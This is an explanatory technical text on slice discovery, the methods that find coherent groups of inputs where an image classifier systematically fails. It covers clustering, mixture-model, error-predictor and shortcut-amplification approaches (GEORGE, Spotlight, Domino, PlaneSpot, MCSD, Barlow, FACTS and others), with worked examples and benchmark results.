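Hospitals often store a written report and technical details alongside each X-ray. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) tested whether adding this information to the embedding helps. They turned the technical details into short sentences and used BioMedCLIP, a medical image–text model, to embed the image, the report and these sentences. They then joined the embeddings with equal weight and ran Domino's mixture model on the result.

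The researchers trained classifiers with three planted failures and compared seven combinations of inputs. Images with metadata beat images alone on all three, though only narrowly on noisy labels:

| Planted failure | Image only | Image + metadata | Image + report + metadata | Metadata only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, with medical devices as a shortcut | 0.567 | 0.638 | 0.568 | 0.538 |
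| Enlarged heart, with side views rare in training | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.742 | 0.909 |
| Any abnormality, with wrong labels on frontal views | 0.667 | 0.687 | 0.513 | 0.364 |

The figures are mean precision-at-10. The 0.909 for metadata alone is less impressive because the metadata records whether an X-ray is a side view, so a search over recorded attributes could have used that column directly. The shortcut is a better test of hidden failures. On that test, metadata raised the score by about 7 points, while using all three sources gave no improvement over the image alone.

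On noisy labels, only three of the seven combinations beat a baseline of 0.672, the share of all misclassified X-rays that had the planted attribute. Metadata alone produced no valid slice in more than half of the runs. Each test set had only 300 X-rays, 60 of them from the planted group. Every combination improved when Liu and colleagues raised that group's share from 20% to 30%. With so few examples of a failure, a clustering algorithm may miss it even when the embedding is suitable.

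## Grouping errors with clustering and mixture models

Once every input has an embedding, an algorithm must decide which inputs form a slice. Ordinary clustering does this badly because it ignores whether the classifier got an example right and tends to overlook small groups. GEORGE, Spotlight, Domino, PlaneSpot and MCSD tackle these problems, each fixing some weakness in earlier methods.

### Clustering within each class

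The simplest common algorithm, k-means, places a chosen number of centers among the points and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then repeatedly moves the centers and reassigns the points until the total squared distance between the points and their assigned centers stops falling. A Gaussian mixture model describes the data as several overlapping clusters, each with its own center and spread, and gives every point a probability of belonging to each cluster.

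Sohoni and colleagues tried both k-means and mixture models for GEORGE and found that they often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. This can happen with k-means because it minimizes the total squared distance between points and their cluster centers. Suppose 5,000 points are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and 60 more are spread the same way around 5. With two clusters, giving the small group its own cluster leaves a total of about 5,060. Cutting the large group in half and adding the small group to the nearer half leaves only about 2,900, so k-means does that instead of separating the 60 points.

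Allowing more clusters makes it likelier that the small group gets one of its own. But too many clusters break ordinary data into fragments, some of which have high error rates by chance. GEORGE therefore splits the data too finely on purpose and then undoes most of the splits:

1. It takes the training examples of one class and compresses their embeddings with UMAP, a technique that turns long lists of numbers into short ones while keeping near neighbors close. On two of the four datasets, GEORGE instead used the single number that measures distance from the decision boundary.
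2. It clusters the result with every number of clusters from 2 to 10 and keeps the version with the best average silhouette score. For a point whose average distance is *a* to its own cluster and *b* to the nearest other cluster, the score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*).
3. It splits each cluster into five.
4. It keeps a piece as a separate cluster only if the piece exceeds a minimum size and its points have a higher silhouette score than they had before the split. All other points go back to their original cluster.
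5. It repeats the procedure for the next class.

GEORGE skips the splitting in steps 3 and 4 when each example is represented by a single number, because splitting one-dimensional data this way produced strange intervals.

Some of the clusters matched subclasses that nobody had labeled for the experiment. On handwritten digits, 60% of runs split the 7s into two styles. A small cluster often consisted mostly of 7s with a bar through the stem, and accuracy on these 7s was below 90%. On skin lesions, 70% of runs produced a cluster of harmless lesions in which at least 77% of the images showed cases that had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster.

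GEORGE is designed mainly to supply groups for retraining a classifier, and it is less suitable for auditing one. The classifier's errors don't directly influence the clusters unless GEORGE uses the distance from the decision boundary. It also cannot find a failure that spans several classes. Its running time grows faster than the number of examples because the silhouette score compares pairs of points.

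### Searching for the region with the highest loss

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, replaced clustering with a direct search for the part of the embedding space where the classifier does worst. Their method, Spotlight, uses the classifier's last-layer features *x*ᵢ and its loss ℓᵢ on each example. It places a round region, the spotlight, with center μ and a width set by τ, and gives each example a weight:

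*k*ᵢ = max(1 − τ‖*x*ᵢ − μ‖², 0)

The weight is 1 at the center, 0.75 halfway to the edge and 0 outside. Spotlight then looks for the center and width that

maximize Σᵢ *k*ᵢℓᵢ / Σᵢ *k*ᵢ, subject to Σᵢ *k*ᵢ ≥ *S*.

The first expression is the weighted average loss inside the spotlight. The condition sets a minimum size *S*, without which the spotlight would shrink onto the single example with the highest loss.

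The search starts with a spotlight wide enough to cover the whole dataset and adjusts it in 5,000 small steps. d'Eon and colleagues used a penalty instead of a strict minimum size, and it applies when the total weight falls below *S* plus a margin. The margin is almost as large as the dataset at first and shrinks to 5% of *S*, so the spotlight narrows gradually.

To find further regions, Spotlight reduces the loss of every example that it has already covered:

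ℓᵢ′ = (1 − *k*ᵢ / maxⱼ *k*ⱼ) × ℓᵢ

The loss of an example with a loss of 2 and half the maximum weight falls to 1, and the loss of any example with the maximum weight falls to 0. The search then runs again on the reduced losses. Each spotlight took less than a minute to find, even on large datasets.

For a classifier that predicted gender from photographs of faces, the first five spotlights contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black people in poor light, and Asian people. GEORGE divided the same data into six clusters, and the images in the worst three had little in common beyond their label. On ImageNet, the spotlights grouped images from different classes into broad categories, such as tools, dogs and people at work, where the classifier confused the specific labels. GEORGE could not run on ImageNet because its clustering failed on classes of only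 50 images. d'Eon and colleagues judged the coherence of these groups by eye, but also measured average loss. On three of four datasets, the first spotlight had a higher average loss than any cluster from an ordinary Gaussian mixture. On the fourth, two clusters had a higher loss than the spotlight but contained fewer examples.

The results on 6,000 chest X-rays were less convincing. Spotlight found images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both patterns were also easy to notice in the images with the highest losses.

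The minimum size makes small groups hard to find, as it does in searches over tables. Suppose *S* is 200 in a test set of 10,000 images, and the classifier gets every image in a group of 40 wrong. No image can have a weight above 1, so the group can make up at most a fifth of the spotlight's weight. If each error counts as a loss of 1 and the surrounding images have a 5% error rate, the average loss is at most 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. A larger region with a 30% error rate would rank higher.

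### Modeling embeddings and errors together

Spotlight measures errors only by their loss, which can be the same for a false alarm and a missed case, so one spotlight may mix the two. Eyuboglu and colleagues designed Domino to separate them. They first tried a simpler method, adding the loss to each embedding as an extra number and then clustering as usual. This often failed to find underperforming slices, probably because a single number has little influence among hundreds of others.

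Domino instead fits a mixture model jointly to the embedding *z*, the true label *y* and the classifier's prediction *ŷ*. The model assumes that each example comes from a random process that first picks a slice *j* with probability P(*S* = *j*). The process then draws an embedding from a normal distribution with that slice's mean and variances, a label from the slice's label frequencies, and a prediction from its prediction frequencies. Within a slice, the three draws are independent. A slice of missed pneumothoraces, for example, would have mostly positive labels and mostly negative predictions.

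Fitting the model means choosing the parameters that maximize

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*S* = *j*) × P(*z*ᵢ | *S* = *j*) × P(*y*ᵢ | *S* = *j*)^γ × P(*ŷ*ᵢ | *S* = *j*)^γ.

This is the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the data, with an added weight γ on the labels and predictions. At γ = 0, labels and predictions have no influence and Domino reduces to an ordinary Gaussian mixture. Raising γ increases their influence relative to the embedding.

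If Domino knew which examples belonged to each slice, it could easily compute the slice's parameters, and if it knew the parameters, it could easily compute the memberships. It knows neither at first, so it alternates between them, using a standard procedure called expectation-maximization:

1. Domino starts with a rough guess about membership. It assigns each slice to a cell of the confusion matrix, the table that sorts examples by true and predicted label. One slice therefore begins with mostly false positives, another with mostly true positives, and so on. A little random noise keeps slices that share a cell from being identical.
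2. In the maximization step, it recomputes each slice's overall weight, mean, variances, label frequencies and prediction frequencies. Each example counts in proportion to its probability of belonging to the slice.
3. In the expectation step, it recomputes those probabilities. For each slice, it multiplies the four factors in the formula above, then divides by the sum of the products over all slices.
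4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood stops improving.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also tried starting from k-means clusters of the embeddings, but the resulting slices mixed correct predictions with errors.

#### A worked example

Suppose that all examples have the same true label, so the label factor cancels out, and that each embedding is a single number. There are two slices, both with a variance of 1:

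| | Weight | Mean | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice A | 0.9 | 0 | 5% |
| Slice B | 0.1 | 2 | 60% |

Consider a misclassified example at 1, halfway between the means. Its embedding fits both slices equally well, so the embedding factor cancels out too. The probability that the example belongs to B is then

0.1 × 0.6^γ / (0.1 × 0.6^γ + 0.9 × 0.05^γ).

This probability is 0.10 at γ = 0, 0.57 at γ = 1 and 0.94 at γ = 2. For a correctly classified example at the same place, the calculation uses the rates of correct predictions, 0.4 and 0.95, instead of the error rates, and the probability at γ = 1 is only 0.045. Domino can therefore separate errors from correctly classified neighbors that look the same.

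Counting examples gives the same answer for γ = 1. Of 1,000 examples at this point, 900 come from A, including 45 errors, and 100 come from B, including 60 errors. B therefore accounts for 60 of the 105 errors (57%) and 40 of the 895 correct predictions (4.5%).

Values of γ above 1 exaggerate the difference. At γ = 2, B would receive about 99 of the 105 errors and 17 of the correct predictions, so its error rate among these examples would appear to be 85% instead of 60%. The next maximization step re-estimates B's error rate from these memberships, which can raise it further.

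The error rate within a returned slice can therefore be misleading. Plumb and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. If a method returned only the other 10%, the classifier would appear to fail on all such photographs. To measure the real error rate, the developer needs a new sample of photographs of zebras with people, chosen without regard to the classifier's predictions.

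Eyuboglu and colleagues nevertheless set γ to 10. That would be far too high in the one-dimensional example, where an error would go to B even if it lay ten standard deviations from A's mean on the side away from B. But real embeddings have many dimensions, and the embedding factor multiplies the evidence from all of them. Domino typically compresses large embeddings to 128 dimensions. If the two means were half a standard deviation apart in each dimension, an example at A's mean would be about nine million times as likely under A as under B, based on the embedding alone. The fact that the example was an error would favor B by only 144 to 1 at γ = 2, but by about 62 billion to 1 at γ = 10. A suitable γ thus depends on the number of dimensions and the distance between the slices, and the user does not know that distance in advance.

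#### Choosing which slices to return

The mixture model covers the whole dataset, including regions where the classifier does well. Domino fits 25 slices and returns those with the largest gap between labels and predictions:

gap = Σ꜀ |share of predictions for class *c* − share of labels for class *c*|

If 95% of a slice's labels are positive but only 30% of its predictions are, the gap is 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.3. Opposite errors cancel in this measure, so a slice that was half false positives and half false negatives would have a gap of zero, even though the classifier got every example wrong. Starting each slice from one cell of the confusion matrix makes such mixtures less likely.

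#### Comparing slicing algorithms on the same embeddings

To test the mixture model separately from the embedding, Eyuboglu and colleagues ran five algorithms on the same image–text embeddings: Domino's mixture model, GEORGE, Spotlight, Multiaccuracy (which fits a linear function to the classifier's errors), and a plain split of the data into the cells of the confusion matrix.

On rare and noisy-label slices in natural images, Domino's mixture model reached a mean precision-at-10 of 0.639, 105% higher than the next-best algorithm, GEORGE (implying a score of about 0.31). The comparison may understate how well GEORGE and Spotlight can perform, since both were designed to use the classifier's own features.

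On correlation slices, the plain confusion-matrix split performed best, although it uses no embedding. When a shortcut causes most of a classifier's false positives, collecting the false positives isolates most of the slice, and further clustering can do little except break it up. Eyuboglu and colleagues concluded that inspecting the confusion matrix may be enough when the correlation is strong. This takes almost no effort, so a developer can reasonably try it first.

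### Clustering a two-dimensional map

Plumb and colleagues suspected that methods such as Domino use too many dimensions, since clustering is generally easier with fewer. Their method, PlaneSpot, uses two, plus the classifier's confidence:

1. It takes all test images of one class and extracts the classifier's last-layer features.
2. It compresses the features to two coordinates with scvis, a technique that biologists developed to identify cell types, including rare ones. It then rescales the coordinates to run from 0 to 1.
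3. It adds a third number, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a small weight *w*.
4. It fits a Gaussian mixture model to these three numbers. The Bayesian information criterion, which balances how well a model fits against how many parameters it has, determines the number of clusters.
5. It ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

The third step resembles the idea that failed in the Domino paper, but here the confidence is one of three numbers instead of one of hundreds. On a set of benchmark models used for tuning, PlaneSpot found 57% of the planted slices without the confidence and 95% with it.

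PlaneSpot also found fewer slices when its map had more than four coordinates. In a separate test on 50 benchmark models, it found 85% of the planted slices with two coordinates and 86% with four, but only 66% with eight and 53% with sixteen. The extra coordinates may have made clustering harder or reduced the influence of the classifier's confidence. When the map was made with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, PlaneSpot found only 70% with two coordinates, compared with 86% for t-SNE, which, like scvis, is designed to keep neighbors together.

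The ranking multiplies a cluster's error rate by its number of errors, so it favors clusters where both are high. A cluster of 400 images with 200 errors scores 0.5 × 200 = 100. A cluster of 2,000 images with the same number of errors scores 20, and a cluster of 40 images with 24 errors scores 14.4. The small cluster ranks low but stays on the list, because there is no minimum size. PlaneSpot handles one class at a time, so every error in a cluster is an image of that class that the classifier missed.

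PlaneSpot often merges two or more separate slices into one cluster. Plumb and colleagues examined the maps for ten benchmark models for which this merging was the main reason it missed slices. In eight of the ten, a person could easily see the planted slices as separate groups on the map, so the clustering step had merged them.

### Replacing clusters with a graph of neighbors

Yu and colleagues argue that all these methods promote coherence only indirectly, by looking for clusters. Their method, MCSD (manifold compactness based error slice discovery), includes a measure of coherence in the quantity it maximizes.

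The measure assumes that complex data such as photographs lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, like points on neighboring turns of a spiral. A Gaussian cluster is elliptical, so it fits a curved group badly.

MCSD approximates the surface with a graph. It links each example to its ten nearest neighbors in the embedding space, setting *q*ᵢⱼ to 1 if *j* is among the neighbors of *i* and to 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a slice is

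(1 / size of slice) × Σ *q*ᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of members.

This is the average number of a member's ten nearest neighbors that also belong to the slice, so it ranges from 0 to 10.

To test compactness as a measure of coherence, Yu and colleagues compared broad and narrow groups in CelebA. A narrower group, such as "blond men" instead of "blond people", should be more coherent. After the researchers sampled the groups down to equal size, compactness rose with every narrowing. Variance, a standard measure of spread, should have fallen but sometimes rose, as it did from 36.2 for blond people to 39.6 for blond men.

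MCSD then assigns each example a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and solves the following problem:

maximize Σᵢ *w*ᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*q*ᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ *w*ᵢ ≤ α*n*.

The first term is the total loss in the slice, and the second rewards links between its members. The user sets λ, which controls how much coherence counts, and α, the maximum share of the *n* examples the slice may contain. The examples with the highest weights form the slice. MCSD then removes them and runs again to find another slice.

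Unlike Domino with a large γ, MCSD rewards keeping correctly classified examples that lie among the errors. With λ = 1, adding an isolated error with a loss of 3 to the slice raises the total by 3. Adding a correctly classified image with a loss of 0.1 that shares links in both directions with eight members raises it by 0.1 + 16 = 16.1. The slice is therefore more likely to cover a whole region, including the cases the classifier gets right.

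On CelebA photographs of blond people, the classifier's accuracy was 76.4% overall and 33.8% on the slice MCSD found. A random sample from that slice showed only men. Domino found a slice with similar accuracy, 34.6%, but a sample from it included both men and women. MCSD's slice was also more compact, scoring 8.09 against 6.07, but MCSD maximizes compactness, so this comparison favors it. MCSD also beat Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot on a more independent test, precision-at-10 on planted rare, correlation and noisy-label slices.

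Since MCSD needs only a loss for each example, it also works on models that do more than classify. Yu and colleagues applied it to a model that locates objects in driving scenes. The images they sampled from the pedestrian and traffic light slices were all taken at night. For pedestrians, average precision, a standard score for such models, was 53.8% on the slice and 71.4% overall.

The method is slower than competing methods. It took 171 seconds on 16,811 photographs, compared with 26 for Domino, but it is still fast enough for an occasional audit.

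### Settings that depend on the answer

Each method asks the user to make a choice that affects which slices it can find. Plumb and colleagues measured the effect on 20 models with planted slices, changing one setting per method:

| Method | Setting | Share of planted slices found |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | Minimum size, as a share of the data | 49% at 0.5%; 88% at 1%; 88% at 2%; 48% at 4% |
| Domino | γ | 48% at 5; 72% at 10; 70% at 15; 60% at 20 |
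| PlaneSpot | Weight *w* on confidence | 57% at 0; 95% at 0.025; 88% at 0.05; 87% at 0.1 |

Each model had only one to three planted slices, so differences of a few points mean little. But doubling Spotlight's minimum size from 2% to 4% of the data cut its success rate almost in half, and so did halving the minimum from 1% to 0.5%.

Spotlight's two best settings, minimum sizes of 1% and 2%, did equally well on average, but their results differed on slices defined by five, six and seven visual features. Each additional feature roughly halves the number of images that fit the definition, so these slices vary considerably in size. A real classifier may have both large and small error slices, in which case no single minimum size will suit all of them.

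Choosing the number of clusters involves a similar compromise. When Sohoni and colleagues set it by hand on the handwritten digits, the retrained classifier's accuracy on its worst subclass was 95.0% with two clusters per class, 96.3% with five and 90.8% with a hundred. MCSD doesn't use clusters, but its results depend on the slice size α. On the blond photographs, a slice of 0.5% of the data had a compactness of only 1.00, while a slice of 30% was compact but had an accuracy of 67.7%, not far below the overall accuracy.

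Plumb and colleagues could choose good settings because they had planted the slices and could check which ones each method found. A developer looking for unknown error slices can't choose settings this way, because there is no list of the classifier's true slices to check against.

Without such a list, researchers have mostly relied on judgment. d'Eon and colleagues tried spotlights covering 0.1% to 10% of the data. The smallest were too selective to show a pattern and the largest were too inclusive, so the researchers settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower γ when the slices look incoherent and raise it when the classifier does not underperform on them. Both approaches require someone to recognize a coherent slice, and people may be less likely to recognize a pattern nobody expected.

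Yu and colleagues choose λ automatically. They search for a slice in one half of the validation data and evaluate it on the other half, then pick the λ that gives the most compact slice with accuracy at least 15 percentage points below overall accuracy. This guards against slices that look bad only by chance, but it relies on compactness in the chosen embedding matching what a person would find coherent. The procedure does not choose α, which Yu and colleagues set from experience at 5% for validation sets of fewer than 5,000 examples and 1% for larger ones.

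## Predicting a classifier's errors with directions and decision trees

Another way to find error slices is to train a second, much simpler model to predict which examples the classifier gets wrong, then see which features the simpler model uses. Unlike a set of clusters, this model makes predictions that a developer can check on new examples. If it does no better than chance, it has not found a usable pattern.

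The error predictor has to be simple so that a person can interpret it and so that it doesn't just memorize individual mistakes. But a simple model can represent only certain kinds of failure.

### Fitting the residual errors

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, call the second model an auditor and fit it to the classifier's residuals. If an example's label *y* is 0 or 1 and the classifier gives the label 1 a probability of *f*(*x*), the residual is *f*(*x*) − *y*. A confident false alarm has a residual near 1, and a confident miss has one near −1. The classifier is "multiaccurate" if, for every function *c* in a chosen class of simple functions,

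E[*c*(*x*) × (*f*(*x*) − *y*)] ≤ α.

Here *c* takes values between −1 and 1, and α is a tolerance. If *c* is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the left side is the group's share of the data times its average residual. The method searches for functions that break this condition and uses them to correct the classifier:

1. It splits a labeled validation set by predicted class, because false alarms and misses may have different causes.
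2. It fits the auditor to the residuals on the whole set and on each part.
3. It takes the function that matches the residuals best, and stops if the match is no greater than α.
4. Otherwise, it uses that function to adjust the classifier's predictions, then audits the adjusted predictions.

Passing the audit gives a weaker guarantee for smaller groups. Suppose a group makes up a share γ of the data, and some function in the class reproduces the group's correct labels with an average discrepancy of τ. Kim and colleagues prove that the error rate on the group is at most 2(α + τ)/γ. If α + τ is 0.01, this limit is 5% for a group with 40% of the data, but 50% for a group with 4%.

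In the main experiment, the researchers trained a gender classifier on CelebA, where it was 98.4% accurate. They audited it on 855 faces from the balanced collection Buolamwini and Gebru built for *Gender Shades*. The auditor, which received no skin-type labels, was a linear regression on embeddings from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images. The table shows error rates on 415 other faces after five rounds, alongside those from retraining the classifier's last two layers on the same 855 faces.

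| Group | Original classifier | After auditing | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Darker-skinned men | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The auditor also scores each image, so a person can inspect the highest-scoring ones. In the first round, these showed both lighter- and darker-skinned women, while the lowest-scoring images showed men in suits. In the second round, the highest-scoring images all showed darker-skinned women. The first correction had apparently removed the broader pattern and exposed a narrower one. But this interpretation is based on a handful of images, and the researchers already knew which group to expect.

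On another set of faces, 79% of them men, the error rate fell from 23.1% to 11.3% for women but rose from 0.7% to 3.2% for men. Kim and colleagues prove that their method does "no harm" to groups the auditor can identify, but this guarantee allows a group's error rate to triple and then rise by a further margin.

### A decision tree over visible features

A linear auditor gives every image a score, but the scores don't show what the high-scoring images have in common. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduced Barlow, a method that instead uses a decision tree to divide images by a few conditions, such as "feature 1456 is below 0.36".

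Such a condition is useful only if a person can tell what feature 1456 represents. Barlow therefore takes its features from an adversarially robust network, one trained to classify images correctly even after small changes designed to mislead it. Altering an image to strengthen one of this network's features tends to produce a recognizable pattern, whereas with an ordinary network the changes are often invisible. The classifier under study can be a different network. Barlow works as follows:

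1. It collects all images with a given label, to study misses, or all images with a given prediction, to study false alarms.
2. It keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the classifier is wrong.
3. It fits a tree with at most three levels of conditions to predict the errors.
4. It ranks the tree's final groups, or leaves, by error rate times share of all errors, which gives the same order as PlaneSpot's ranking.
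5. For each feature in the tree, it shows the images with the highest values, heatmaps of the relevant regions, and copies altered to strengthen the feature.

For example, a standard ImageNet classifier got 30.9% of purses wrong. Barlow split them on a feature that appeared to represent buckles. The error rate was 41.8% where the feature was weak, and this group contained 64% of the errors. These figures imply that the group contained about 47% of the purses and that the error rate on the rest was 21%. The classifier is therefore about twice as likely to get a purse wrong if the buckle is missing, but it still recognizes most purses without one. Some patterns were stronger, such as the error rate on tiger cats, which rose from 49.7% to 87.5% when a feature for close-up faces was weak.

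Singla and colleagues counted how many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had a top leaf that contained at least 20% of the errors and had an error rate at least 10 points above the class average. When they grouped images by label, 59.6% of classes met this standard with one-level trees and 90.0% with three-level trees. These numbers are probably too high, because Barlow fits and scores each tree on the same images, so some leaves will qualify by chance. The images also came from the classifier's own training set, which had more examples per class than the validation set but is a poorer guide to errors on new images. Barlow found 43% of planted slices in generated images and 9% in photographs, far fewer than PlaneSpot.

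#### Whether people could read the features

The researchers showed 1,200 feature visualizations to 312 crowd workers, usually with five workers per feature. For more than 800 features, the workers' average ratings for ease of description and confidence were above the midpoint of the scale. But workers could be confident and still disagree. They rated one scuba-diver feature easy to describe, but their five short descriptions were "tube or human", "glowing faces", "black", "monkey-like" and "square face".

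A second study involved 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft: five engineers, four researchers, three data scientists and two applied scientists. In a one-hour session, each participant imagined they were about to deploy an ImageNet classifier and examined two-level trees for two groups of images. The first group came from five whose features crowd workers had found easy to describe, and the second was picked at random.

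All 14 participants could describe the features for at least one group, and ten could do so for both. The others struggled with features that mixed concepts, such as sky and wires, or could not see how a feature's value related to its appearance. Participants noticed several apparent shortcuts, including a seat-belt feature that seemed to detect hair. They most often proposed collecting more varied data.

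The study shows that practitioners can form plausible explanations from Barlow's output within an hour. It did not test whether the explanations were correct or the proposed fixes would work, and it had no comparison group that examined the errors without Barlow.

### One direction for each class

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, returned to a linear model but fitted it in CLIP's embedding space. For each class, they trained a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for a flat boundary between the validation images the classifier got right and those it got wrong. If *z*ᵢ is an image's embedding, and *c*ᵢ is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for an error, the SVM chooses *w* and *b* to

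minimize ½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σᵢ max(0, 1 − *c*ᵢ(*w* · *z*ᵢ + *b*)).

The first term favors a wide gap between the two sides, and the second penalizes images that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. *C* sets the balance between the two terms. Jain and colleagues also gave errors extra weight so that the far more numerous correct predictions would not dominate.

The vector *w* points from failure to success. Each image's score is *w* · *z* + *b*, and the images with the lowest scores should show the failure most clearly. CLIP embeds text in the same space, so the direction can also rank captions.

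#### Measuring how consistent a failure is

An SVM will find some direction for every class, even if the errors have nothing in common. To check whether a class's errors do have something in common, Jain and colleagues used cross-validation. They trained the SVM on half of the validation images, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct predictions that the SVM identifies as correct and the share of errors that it identifies as errors. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, no matter how rare errors are.

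In the example of 10,000 images, treated as a single class, the slice has 400 images and 200 errors, and there are 298 errors elsewhere. An SVM that flagged exactly this slice would catch 40% of the errors and wrongly flag 2% of the correct predictions, for a balanced accuracy of 69%. If the classifier got the whole slice wrong, the score would be 79%. But if the slice had only 40 images and contained 24 of 500 errors, an SVM that flagged exactly that slice would score only 52%. A high score is therefore good evidence of a widespread pattern of errors, but small patterns can exist even when the score is low.

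Jain and colleagues tested the measure on classifiers that predicted whether people in CelebA photographs were old or young. They made gender a shortcut by including up to eight times as many old men as old women, and as many young women as young men. The score rose as this correlation grew stronger. On CIFAR-100, the score also rose as they removed more of one subclass from each category, while accuracy on those subclasses fell.

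In the main CelebA experiment, the ratio was four to one. The classifier was right on 54% of old women and 57% of young men, but on more than 90% of old men and young women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test data but 89% of the images the SVMs flagged as errors. The SVMs also isolated these two groups more consistently than Domino did, although the researchers ran Domino with two slices instead of its usual 25. Retraining the classifier with double weight on flagged training images raised accuracy on both groups by two to three points, almost as much as using the true gender labels did.

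The choice of embedding mattered here too. General ImageNet features worked nearly as well as CLIP, but the classifier's own features added little information beyond its confidence. The classifier had fitted its training data almost perfectly, so an SVM trained on those features predicted no training errors, even in the difficult groups.

On real chest X-rays, the pattern was weaker. Jain and colleagues studied images without effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The classifier was wrong on 12.6% of them, but the SVM flagged 28.1%. Of the flagged images, 59.8% were front-to-back views, compared with 38.2% of all images in the class. Such views are common for patients too ill to stand. The published shares imply an error rate of about 18% on these views and 9% on the others. The SVM had therefore found a real difference, but in an attribute the dataset already records.

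### Strengthening the shortcut first

Both clustering and error prediction can miss a shortcut if the classifier has also learned to handle many of the exceptions. Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *FACTS*, dealt with this by training another model to rely on the shortcut more heavily. FACTS stands for "First Amplify Correlations and Then Slice", and has two stages:

1. It trains a new model on the same data with strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that pushes the model toward simple rules. If most birds in the data stand on grass, "grass means bird" may be the simplest rule available. FACTS tries several penalties and keeps the one for which the probability given to the correct label varies most within each class. A model that follows the shortcut will be confidently right on typical images and confidently wrong on exceptions.
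2. It fits a mixture model to each class separately. Like Domino, it uses CLIP embeddings, but it replaces Domino's labels and predictions with the biased model's raw scores for every class. It then ranks the resulting slices by accuracy, lowest first.

Yenamandra and colleagues compared FACTS with Domino and the SVM method on Waterbirds, CelebA and NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in labeled contexts. Waterbirds and CelebA have at most one slice per class where the shortcut fails. For NICO++, they linked each of six categories to one of six contexts, such as birds to grass, which left five slices per category where the shortcut fails. The table gives precision-at-10.

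| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++, 75% correlation | NICO++, 95% correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM directions | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Domino | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| FACTS | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The SVM scores low on NICO++ mostly because it has only one direction per class. Its ten top images must cover five separate slices, so its average precision cannot exceed 0.2. A score of 0.19 means that nearly all of those images break the shortcut, but the method could not sort them by context.

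Domino has no such limit, so its comparison with FACTS is more informative. On the 95% version, FACTS had a precision of 0.58 using only the biased model's scores and 0.38 using only CLIP. With CLIP and an ordinary model's class scores, its precision was only 0.36, so the amplified shortcut accounts for most of the advantage. On average, the best-matching FACTS slice still recovered only 34% of a true slice's members, compared with 15% for Domino.

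The amplified model differs from the classifier that a developer plans to deploy. In the NICO++ experiment, an ordinary classifier's training accuracy was almost identical on typical and exceptional images, while the amplified model's differed by 23 points. FACTS can therefore reveal a shortcut that the training data encourages even when the original classifier seems to do well. The developer still has to test whether the original classifier fails on new examples of the slice.

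FACTS also assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn than the correct rule and that no image contains more than one shortcut. It does not search for mislabeled or ambiguous groups. *UNBOX* (2026) also targets shortcuts but requires only a classifier's output probabilities, while FACTS requires the training data and several training runs. On Waterbirds, UNBOX identified "water" as a cue for water birds and "branch" as a cue for land birds.

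### Matching the predictor to the failure

Suppose a classifier fails on the darkest and the brightest photographs of a class but does well on those in between. If brightness varies along a line in the embedding space, the failures lie at opposite ends. A single flat boundary can separate only one end from the rest, so an SVM would find at most one of the two groups of failures. Jain and colleagues left separating several failures within one class to future work. One possible approach is to search for errors and correct them in repeated rounds, as in Multiaccuracy, since correcting the first pattern can expose the next.

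A decision tree with two conditions could isolate the darkest and brightest photographs, but only if the robust network has a feature that tracks brightness. FACTS could put the two groups in separate slices if dark photographs usually belonged to one class and bright ones to another. It would have no shortcut to amplify if the photographs were hard to classify only because they had lost detail.

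## Putting a discovered slice into words

A method based on clustering returns a set of images, often with a score for how strongly each one belongs to the slice. But to collect more training images of the same kind, or to check on new data whether the classifier fails on them, a developer has to know what the images have in common. A description such as "cars in snow" turns the set into a hypothesis that the classifier underperforms on images of cars in snow. People can write these descriptions after looking at the images, but Domino was the first slice discovery method to generate them automatically.

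### Matching a slice to a phrase

Domino's embeddings place images and text in the same space, so it can look for the phrase that best matches a slice:

1. It starts with a list of candidate phrases. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues put each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia after "a photo of". For CelebA, a language model filled the blanks in thirty templates about people. For chest X-rays, the candidates came from 159,830 physicians' reports.
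2. It computes an embedding for each phrase.
3. It averages the embeddings of the images in the slice, giving more weight to stronger members.
4. It subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class.
5. It returns the phrase *t* whose embedding *z*ₜ has the largest dot product with the result:

*z*ₜ · (slice average − class average)

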